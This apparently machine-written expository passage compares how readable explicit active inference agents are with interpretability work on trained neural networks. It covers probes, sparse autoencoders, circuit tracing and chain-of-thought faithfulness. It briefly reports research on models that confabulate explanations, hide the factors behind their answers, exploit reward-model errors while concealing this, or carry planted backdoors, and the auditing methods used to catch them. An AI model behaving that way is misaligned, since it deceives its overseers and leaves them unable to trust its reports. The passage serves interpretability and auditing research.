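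The proposed agent has a generative model with three levels. The first level perceives the world and chooses outward actions, as the maze rat does. The second controls attention and takes the first level's posterior beliefs as data for further inference. The third infers where the agent is directing its attention and can redirect it. Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues introduced this design in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (2021) and used it to simulate mind-wandering and the control of attention.

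Suppose the rat's second level has a hidden state for whether the rat paid attention to the card. An attentive rat becomes at least 90% sure of the cheese's location on 90% of trials, and a distracted rat does so on 30%. If the two states start out equally likely and the first level sends a belief of 0.9 to the second, the second level gives "attentive" a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

This belief about a belief can be wrong. The mean-field alarm agent would pass a probability of 1 for burglary to its second level. If that level treated confidence as a sign of clear evidence, it would conclude that the evidence clearly favored burglary, even though an earthquake explained the alarm equally well.

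Albarracin and colleagues call a mental process "transparent" if the agent looks through it without noticing it, like a clean window, and "opaque" if the agent can notice the process itself. Self-access therefore makes a process more opaque in this sense, although it is supposed to make the agent more transparent to people.

### Simulated self-reports

Albarracin and colleagues did not build such an agent. They cite a simulation by Smith, Lane and Parr (2019). *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying emotional awareness* presents a model that reproduces the way people report their own emotions. It also reproduces poor reports, such as attributing an emotion to a bodily cause or sorting feelings into very coarse categories. Seven mechanisms could produce such problems, alone or in combination. The simulation supports the claim that an agent can report a state it has inferred about itself,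 but someone who heard only a poor report might not be able to tell which mechanism had failed.

*Simulating Emotions* (Smith, Parr and Friston, 2019), a companion paper, explains how such a report comes about. In its model, the agent is sad, afraid, angry or happy, and has to infer which. It can attend to five kinds of evidence: whether its feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, how aroused its body is, whether it wants to approach or avoid something, what the social situation is, and who is to blame. It consults up to four of these and then reports an emotion, and it prefers to be told that its report is correct.

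In one trial, the agent noticed an unpleasant feeling, then that someone else was to blame, then an urge to approach, and reported that it was angry. If each cue is 90% reliable, except that blame and the urge to approach provide no evidence about happiness, the probability of anger rises from 0.25 to 0.32 after the first cue, 0.46 after the second and 0.86 after the third.

The agent infers its anger the same way the rat infers where the cheese is. Its report names a hidden cause of its feelings and circumstances but doesn't explain a decision. The researchers also scored the reports' accuracy by comparing them with the answers the same agent gave when its tables were perfectly precise. That score measures how much imprecision harms the reports, but it can't show whether "angry" is the right name for the state.

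*Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021) comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its agent solves a T-shaped maze much like the rat's and is then asked to explain its first or second move. It answers by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence. For the first move, it said that it had not known where the reward was, so it explored by going to the cue. For the second, it said that it had known where the reward was, and went to the right arm to find it. Both answers agreed with the beliefs the agent held at the time.

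However, the agent explains itself by inferring which moves it made, not by looking up the plan scores that led to them. Its designers paired the word "explored" with a first move to the cue, so a rat that went there only to improve its chance of cheese would give the same explanation as one that went only for information. A reader could still tell the two rats apart from their written models. Someone who had watched the agent and seen the cue could also have given both answers without access to its beliefs.

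Parr and Pezzulo then asked the agent to explain moves it had never made. It had no way to answer "I don't know", so it made up an explanation. It first said it had gone straight to the reward on the left without knowing where the reward was, which made little sense under its own model. After hearing this answer, it settled on a more consistent one, that it had guessed wrong.

The agent treats its own words as evidence about what it did, so an auditor's question can change the beliefs the auditor wants to examine. A log made before the questioning would preserve the original beliefs. Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding "I don't know" as an answer, but they expect agents to have difficulty judging what they don't know. They regard all such explanation as confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by the evidence.

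### Two ways for an explanation to fail

Albarracin and colleagues suggest making the explanations more natural by having a large language model put the agent's beliefs into ordinary language. They accept that the language model would be a black box. The explanation may be wrong because the agent's higher level made a wrong inference about the lower level, or because the language model wrote a sentence that doesn't match the belief it received. An engineer would fix the first problem by changing the agent, and the second by changing the language model or its instructions.

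An explicit posterior makes the second kind of failure easy to test for, because anyone can compare each sentence with a stored number. Suppose the rat has seen the card point left, and a language model writes these sentences on its behalf:

| Sentence | Stored values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The cheese is probably on the left." | belief in left: 0.9 | matches |
| "The cheese is definitely on the left." | belief in left: 0.9 | too confident |
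| "I went to the card because it offered the most information." | 0.693 nats for every plan | false |
| "I went to the card because it improved my chance of cheese." | expected log preference: 1.6 for the card plan, 0 for either arm | matches |

The last two checks need the plan scores as well as the posterior. The testers also have to agree beforehand which probabilities count as "probably". Once they have, software could check thousands of sentences.

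A sentence can pass this test and still mislead people. "There was definitely a burglary" matches the alarm agent's stored belief exactly, although the correct probability is 0.526. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that language models gave fluent accounts of an active inference agent even when the agent was wrong.

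Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose the rat has a strong habit of going left, and explains, "I went left because the cheese might be there." Nothing in the explanation is false, but it leaves out the habit, without which the rat would most likely have gone to the card. To find such omissions, a tester has to remove possible causes one at a time, rerun the agent, and check whether the explanation mentions each cause whose removal changed the agent's choice.

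### How well language models explain themselves

Studies of how language models explain their own reasoning give some reason for caution. But those explanations require a model to examine its own workings, which is harder than reading the rat's beliefs when they are supplied as text.

One common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to plant a hint. In the version used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers it did not choose. If the model switches to the professor's answer, they check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint. Suppose the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentions the professor in 60 of those 200 cases. By a simple count, the reasoning would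 be faithful 30% of the time. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models acknowledged planted hints in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against counting in this way, because reasoning that never mentions the hint can still be faithful, and a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The paper's experiments used three sets of questions and three models with three to eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

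Other researchers have cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see how much the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison it describes, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although the researchers tested only one type of hint. It also describes evidence that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, much as the rat's explanation left out its habit.

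A 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, comes closest to checking an agent's statement against a stored belief. They asked language models to judge language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. If the model had special access to its own states, its judgements should have matched its own probabilities better.

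Experiments that change a model's internal state have had more positive results. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, its answer described the concept sensibly. When the concept was writing in capitals, for example, the answer mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Lindsey warns that this setting is unnatural and the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

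A model might also pass such a test by detecting that its own output had become strange. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out by holding the text of the first part of the conversation constant, adding the concept while the model processes that text, and removing it before asking the question. The text is then identical with and without the added concept. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether the researchers had added a concept and which one.

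*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes this a general requirement. A report counts as introspective only if it is accurate, the internal state causes it, and that influence stays inside the model. The report must also come from a representation of the state rather than from translating the state directly into words. Parr and Pezzulo's agent might not qualify, because it becomes sure of its plan partly by observing where it went.

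The emotional agent does better by the looser standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires a relevant causal connection between a system's internal states and the content of its report. The agent's belief that it is angry causes it to report anger. By the same standard, the paper dismisses one of its two examples of apparent introspection in language models as mimicry of how people describe themselves.

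All these researchers have to work out a language model's internal state before they can judge a report about it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, estimates an agent's beliefs both from its internal activity and from what it reports. An explicit agent doesn't require this step, because its posterior is already in its log.

### Explanations without a free-form narrator

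For an agent as simple as the rat, software can produce explanations by filling a template from the log: "The card pointed left. This raised the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.50 to 0.90." The template can't exaggerate a belief. If the log contains no moves, the software can print "no move recorded", whereas Parr and Pezzulo's agent made up an explanation. But the template repeats any mistake in the names, so the umbrella agent would report rain whenever a sprinkler wet the pavement. Templates would also be hard to write for AXIOM, which can have thousands of unnamed clusters.

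People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. Wilson and colleagues say that active inference agents expose the "counterfactual evaluations" behind their choice of plan, which are needed to answer this question. Software can answer it by changing one part of the model and rerunning the planner.

Suppose someone asks why the rat went to the card instead of straight to the left arm. If *p* is the rat's initial belief that the cheese is on the left, going straight to the left arm has an expected log preference of 4p − 2 per step, or 8p − 4 over two steps. The card plan's total is 1.6, and both plans provide the same information. They tie when p = 0.7, so the software could generate this answer: "The rat was only 50% sure that the cheese was on the left. Above 70%, it would have favoured the left arm."

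This explanation is faithful if the rerun uses the same code and settings as the original decision. If the agent acted from a habit network, the software would have to rerun that network, because the planner did not choose the action. More than one explanation may also be correct. The rat would also have stopped favouring the card if its log preference for it had been below −1.6, and someone has to decide which fact to mention.

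Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, propose a way for an agent to decide what to tell an observer. The agent has a second copy of its own model, with different probabilities, to represent what the observer thinks it is doing. It then chooses the message that would most increase the observer's belief in its real intention.

Suppose an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to be going to any of four rooms. The robot is going to room B, and only B and one other room require a key. Telling the observer "I will pick up the key" would raise the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.5. "I will open door B" would raise it to 1, so the robot says that first. In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal much faster from messages chosen this way than from the steps of its plan in forward or reverse order.

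Persiani and Hellström also used the method to make an agent's movements easier to interpret. The agent had to pass through tunnels, stepping on patches of its own colour and avoiding obstacles. With the method, it also avoided patches of other colours, which might have suggested a different goal. At the strongest setting, a measure of how clearly its actions revealed its goal rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. Explaining the goal in words would not require the agent to change its route.

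The results for explanations are only preliminary, and the system was built for other kinds of agent. It might suit an active inference agent well, since such an agent already has a probability model to copy. The system chooses messages by their effect on the observer, so the main risk is that a designer could use it to find the message that best convinces people of a false intention.

Even an honest agent may leave out something an auditor needs. To explain its behaviour, the tunnel agent highlighted its own colour and the obstacles in the scene. It left out the other colours because they would have made the observer think of other goals. To find out whether those colours had affected the agent's route, an auditor would have to remove them and run the agent again.

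## How explicit models compare with neural networks that are studied after training

Researchers also study neural networks by removing a part and running the network again. Anyone who has a network's weights can look up every number in it, although Albarracin and colleagues contrast their readable agents with black boxes. The weights are hard to interpret because they have no labels. Designers choose the architecture and the training objective, and training then sets up to billions of weights whose meaning nobody chose. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what these parts represent and compute, starts roughly where a reader of the rat's tables would start if the tables had a few billion more entries and all their labels were scrambled.

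### Three ways to read a trained network

Most of this work now concerns language models, and most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds to them. Many of the additions come from neurons, small units that each output a single number called an activation.

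The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect texts whose correct labels they know, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the network's activations *x* on each text. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this formula matches the labels:

P(deceptive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes for deception on an open language model with 70 billion parameters. With the threshold set so that a probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. At that threshold, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million ordinary conversations. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it can succeed by using information that the network holds but never uses itself.

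Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has listed in advance. They turned to them because, as Anthropic (2023) argued, many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction shared among several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent "cat", "car" and "boat", and their activations are (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a boat. Neither neuron stands for a single concept. For a cat alone, measuring the activations along the "cat" direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the other two gives −0.5. If a cat and a car appear together, the measurements along their two directions are both only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that seldom occur together.

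A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations *x* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *x* from the features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂f

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. In the example, three features would be enough, and a picture of a car would activate only one of them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The formula favors features that rebuild the activations from few parts, but it doesn't require a feature to match a word people use.

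The rebuilt activations also differ somewhat from the original ones. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features therefore describe a weaker model than the one people use. The usual summary scores can also be high when a network's weights are random, so a high score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network learned.

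Even so, auditors have used these features to find a hidden flaw. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the training had up to three days to find the problem. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders and other methods. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

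Circuit tracing goes further than labelling parts, since it tries to find how they produce a particular output:

1. Choose an output to explain, such as the score the network gives to "Austin" as the next word.
2. Estimate how much each neuron or feature contributed. A common estimate is its activation multiplied by the change in the score for each unit of activation.
3. Keep the largest contributors and repeat the calculation for each of them, to find out what activated it.
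4. Switch off or change the parts that are left, and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a language model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

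*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through a model's neurons and found that explanations using neurons needed no more units than explanations using sparse autoencoder features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

The fourth step gives circuit tracing an advantage over a post-hoc explanation, because a circuit that played no part in the answer would fail that step. But a circuit can pass and still be incomplete. If two neurons each suffice to produce "Austin", switching off only one of them doesn't change the answer. Similarly, removing one fact at a time couldn't explain why the robot stayed outside a room with a closed door and a red light.

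### How many neurons have one job?

Sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary if circuits are already sparse in the neurons, as Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. His argument started a public dispute. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and had earlier helped establish the opposite view. The best-known evidence for that view was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

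Part of the argument comes from rebuilding InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together, as superposition predicts for networks with too few neurons. Gao Yunyi (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a more extreme test from the same essay, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them combined the work of ten earlier curve detectors.

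The figures for language models are less certain. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started studied GPT-2, a much older model. By its most generous measure, short explanations captured over half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or about 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The two studies used different models, tools and standards for success, so the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

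The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata says that a neuron grows offshoots as it develops, like a branch. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection makes sense once someone explains it, but people can link almost any two things by a chain of associations. Cammarata's best reply is to watch neurons develop during training, since the order in which the responses appear is a fact about the network. Another check would be to mix inputs from two unrelated neurons and ask people to explain them as if they came from one. If people found equally convincing chains, the 90% figure would mean much less. Cammarata accepts that the figure changes with how weak activations are treated, and considers it a rough guide.

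*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tests the labels more strictly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When the descriptions stood in for a neuron at its strong activations, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off.

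Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out in ordinary text would activate the neuron. The 73% is a stronger result because it tests whether the description can perform part of the neuron's function.

Critics object mainly to the conclusions people might draw from these results. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and that the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside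 the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the work uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Nanda's position fits a change of strategy that came before the essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose specific safety problems and measure whether a method helps solve them. By that standard, a neuron with a clear label is useful only if the label helps with a task such as catching a deceptive answer.

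Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person can label single neurons without understanding what thousands of them compute together, just as a person can read an agent's tables without being able to predict what it will do when it compares a million plans. Cammarata agrees that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. Gaps in understanding single neurons are also more likely to affect larger circuits. If 3% of neurons are not understood and they are scattered at random, a circuit of 100 neurons has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

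An outside test appeared at the end of November. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within it:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
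| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%) but a larger number of them. At one second per neuron, reading the 286,000 labels behind a single token would take over three days. This challenges the advocates' second premise, that a person can take in the model, but leaves open whether the labels are right. inneratom-ai also found that, under Goodfire's own rule, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that is always on. A study to test the 90% figure is still to come.

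testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, whereas a neuron's description comes from its behaviour on a particular collection of text. AXIOM's type for the player had the same weakness, since its label was accurate until the colours changed.

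Researchers working with Anthropic reached conclusions closer to Cammarata's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. Both times it adds the word "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

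They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still have unrelated functions on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This helps people interpret the model, though explaining one fact may take many labels.

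### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

All these methods look for concepts or calculations. Active inference more specifically provides a probability for each hidden state, which advocates treat as a main advantage over neural networks. But a network trained only to predict the next symbol can also learn to represent such probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues showed this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), using a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs one of three symbols at each step.

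Suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints a symbol, choosing the one that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to work out which state the process is in:

| Symbols seen so far | Belief in state A | Belief in state B | Belief in state C |
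|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

To get the last row, the observer first adjusts its beliefs after the first A to allow for a possible move, giving 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. It then multiplies these by the probabilities of printing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

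Each row is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network would be unlikely to produce this pattern by accident, so it is useful as a fingerprint.

The experimenters trained a transformer on sequences of symbols, without giving it the states, the rules or the triangle. They then recorded its residual stream at every position of every input and fitted a linear map from those activations to the correct beliefs. The projected activations closely matched the fractal, whereas a network that represented only a rough summary of recent symbols should have produced a blur. A closer match was also associated with lower prediction error.

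Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In Mess3, the chance that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must therefore have numbers equivalent to the beliefs. Shai and colleagues also studied a process where next-symbol predictions don't determine the beliefs. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start of a group, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. The observer's beliefs still differ in these three cases, because a first 0 must be followed by 00 or 11, and a first 1 by 01 or 10. The researchers could recover these distinctions from the network's activations,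 but only by combining several layers.

The network may not apply Bayes' rule step by step to calculate its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention processes them in parallel, while the observer in the table updates after each one. The researchers found that parallel processing leads to partial Bayesian updates, whose errors they could predict from the architecture. A transformer can therefore have a characteristic approximation, as a mean-field agent does, and someone who knows that approximation can predict where the transformer's beliefs will be wrong.

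These experiments refute the claim that only agents with written models have beliefs over hidden states, at least under the field's own definition of a belief as a probability distribution. But beliefs are still easier to find in a written model. An auditor knows where to find the rat's belief about the cheese before the rat has moved. The experimenters could find the transformer's beliefs only because they already knew the true process and could calculate the right answers for the map to match. Researchers can fit the same kind of map for a narrow task with known states, such as a board game, but not for a large language model as a whole, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind the text on the internet.

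A successful map also doesn't show whether the network uses the beliefs that the map identifies. To test this, an experimenter could move the activations from the point for "A, A" to the point for "A, B" and check whether the predicted chance of an A next falls from 0.76 to 0.35, as it should if the network uses those beliefs. An active inference explanation also needs preferences, which even a perfect map of beliefs would not supply. The transformer predicts symbols and has no preferences between cheese and shock, so there is no table C to read. A language model trained further to act as an agent may well have something like preferences, but researchers would have to find those separately.

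### Networks built around named concepts

Designers can build concepts into a network from the start instead of searching for them after training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then use only that list to produce the final answer. For example, a network that identifies bird species first predicts features such as wing colour. If a person sees that the predicted wing colour is wrong, they can correct it, and the network then recalculates the species.

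This looks much like a layer of named hidden states, but it has its own weakness. The concepts are usually probabilities, and the network can learn to use their exact values to carry information that the names don't describe. Suppose a warehouse robot has a concept called "obstacle", for which the correct label is 1 for both people and boxes. If the network outputs 0.99 for people and 0.90 for boxes, the box adds a penalty of only 0.105 nats. The next layer can then learn to brake hard above 0.95 and gently below it. A log would show "obstacle: yes" in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell that the robot distinguishes people from boxes.

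Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They gave a network only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and had it classify digits as odd or even. On images of other digits, neither concept should have helped, but the network still did well above chance.

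Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the robot's hidden signal, since 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, and a network with many concepts could still leak information through a pattern of mistakes that look deliberate. An auditor can test for leakage by replacing 0.90 with 0.99 while the camera shows a box. If the robot brakes hard, the number encodes information beyond the concept it is named after.

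The maze rat does not have this problem, because its planner uses 0.90 and 0.99 as probabilities and is not trained to read them as a code. The problem could occur in a deep active inference agent that trains its encoder together with a network that chooses actions from the encoder's beliefs. Labeling that agent's beliefs would not prevent the problem any more than labeling the concepts does.

### The same tests for both

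The evidence so far lines up unevenly:

| Test | Explicit active inference agents | Neural networks studied after training |
|---|---|---|
| Are the labels accurate? | Mostly, where people fixed the features; AXIOM took a recoloured bomber for the player | Tigges and colleagues: descriptions separate passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy |
| How much behaviour do they explain? | All of it for the maze rat; no evidence for larger agents | 73% of the restorable damage from removing one neuron; no evidence for a whole model |
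| Do interventions have the predicted effect? | Yes for AXIOM in one game, when its designers made it ignore colour; no evidence from outsiders | Yes for selected circuits, such as replacing Texas with California |
| Can people find a planted flaw? | No evidence | Three of four teams found a hidden objective |
| How much human effort does it take? | No evidence | Up to three days per team for one audit |

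Explicit models may do better than neural networks in the two rows that have no evidence for explicit models, as their advocates might expect, and the experiments to test this would need few resources. The neural network results also have limits. Researchers chose which circuits to trace, the successful audit teams had the training data, and most of the figures for neurons come from a company that stands to benefit if neurons are readable.

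*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tests auditing. It compares each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that only a certain input triggers. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a probe may still be the better choice when labels are available. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

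The clearest advantage of explicit models may be that they are easier to correct. Deleting an entry from the rat's tables removes the information, unless the rat has already formed a habit from it. Shone and Dunlap tested several methods for making language models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Examining the neurons helped to reveal this, so in this case the tools for reading a network worked better than the tools for editing it.

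The two columns also describe systems with very different abilities. Researchers have demonstrated readable active inference agents on small games, mazes and simple control tasks. The strongest general systems are neural networks, and people already use agents built on them to book flights and reserve hotel rooms. No active inference agent with a readable model comes close to this. Someone who needs a system that can write software therefore has to use a neural network and rely on methods that explain part of it. For a small, stable control task, either kind of system is an option.

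A fair comparison would hold the task and skill level constant. AXIOM and the neural network agent BBF have both played Explode, a game about catching bombs, and BBF is small enough to study thoroughly. An experimenter could train both agents to the same score, plant the same flaw in each, such as a tendency to ignore bombs of one colour, and give each agent to a separate team of specialists for a day. A third team could get only recordings of the games. If that team found the flaw as quickly as the others, access to the agents' internals would not have helped.
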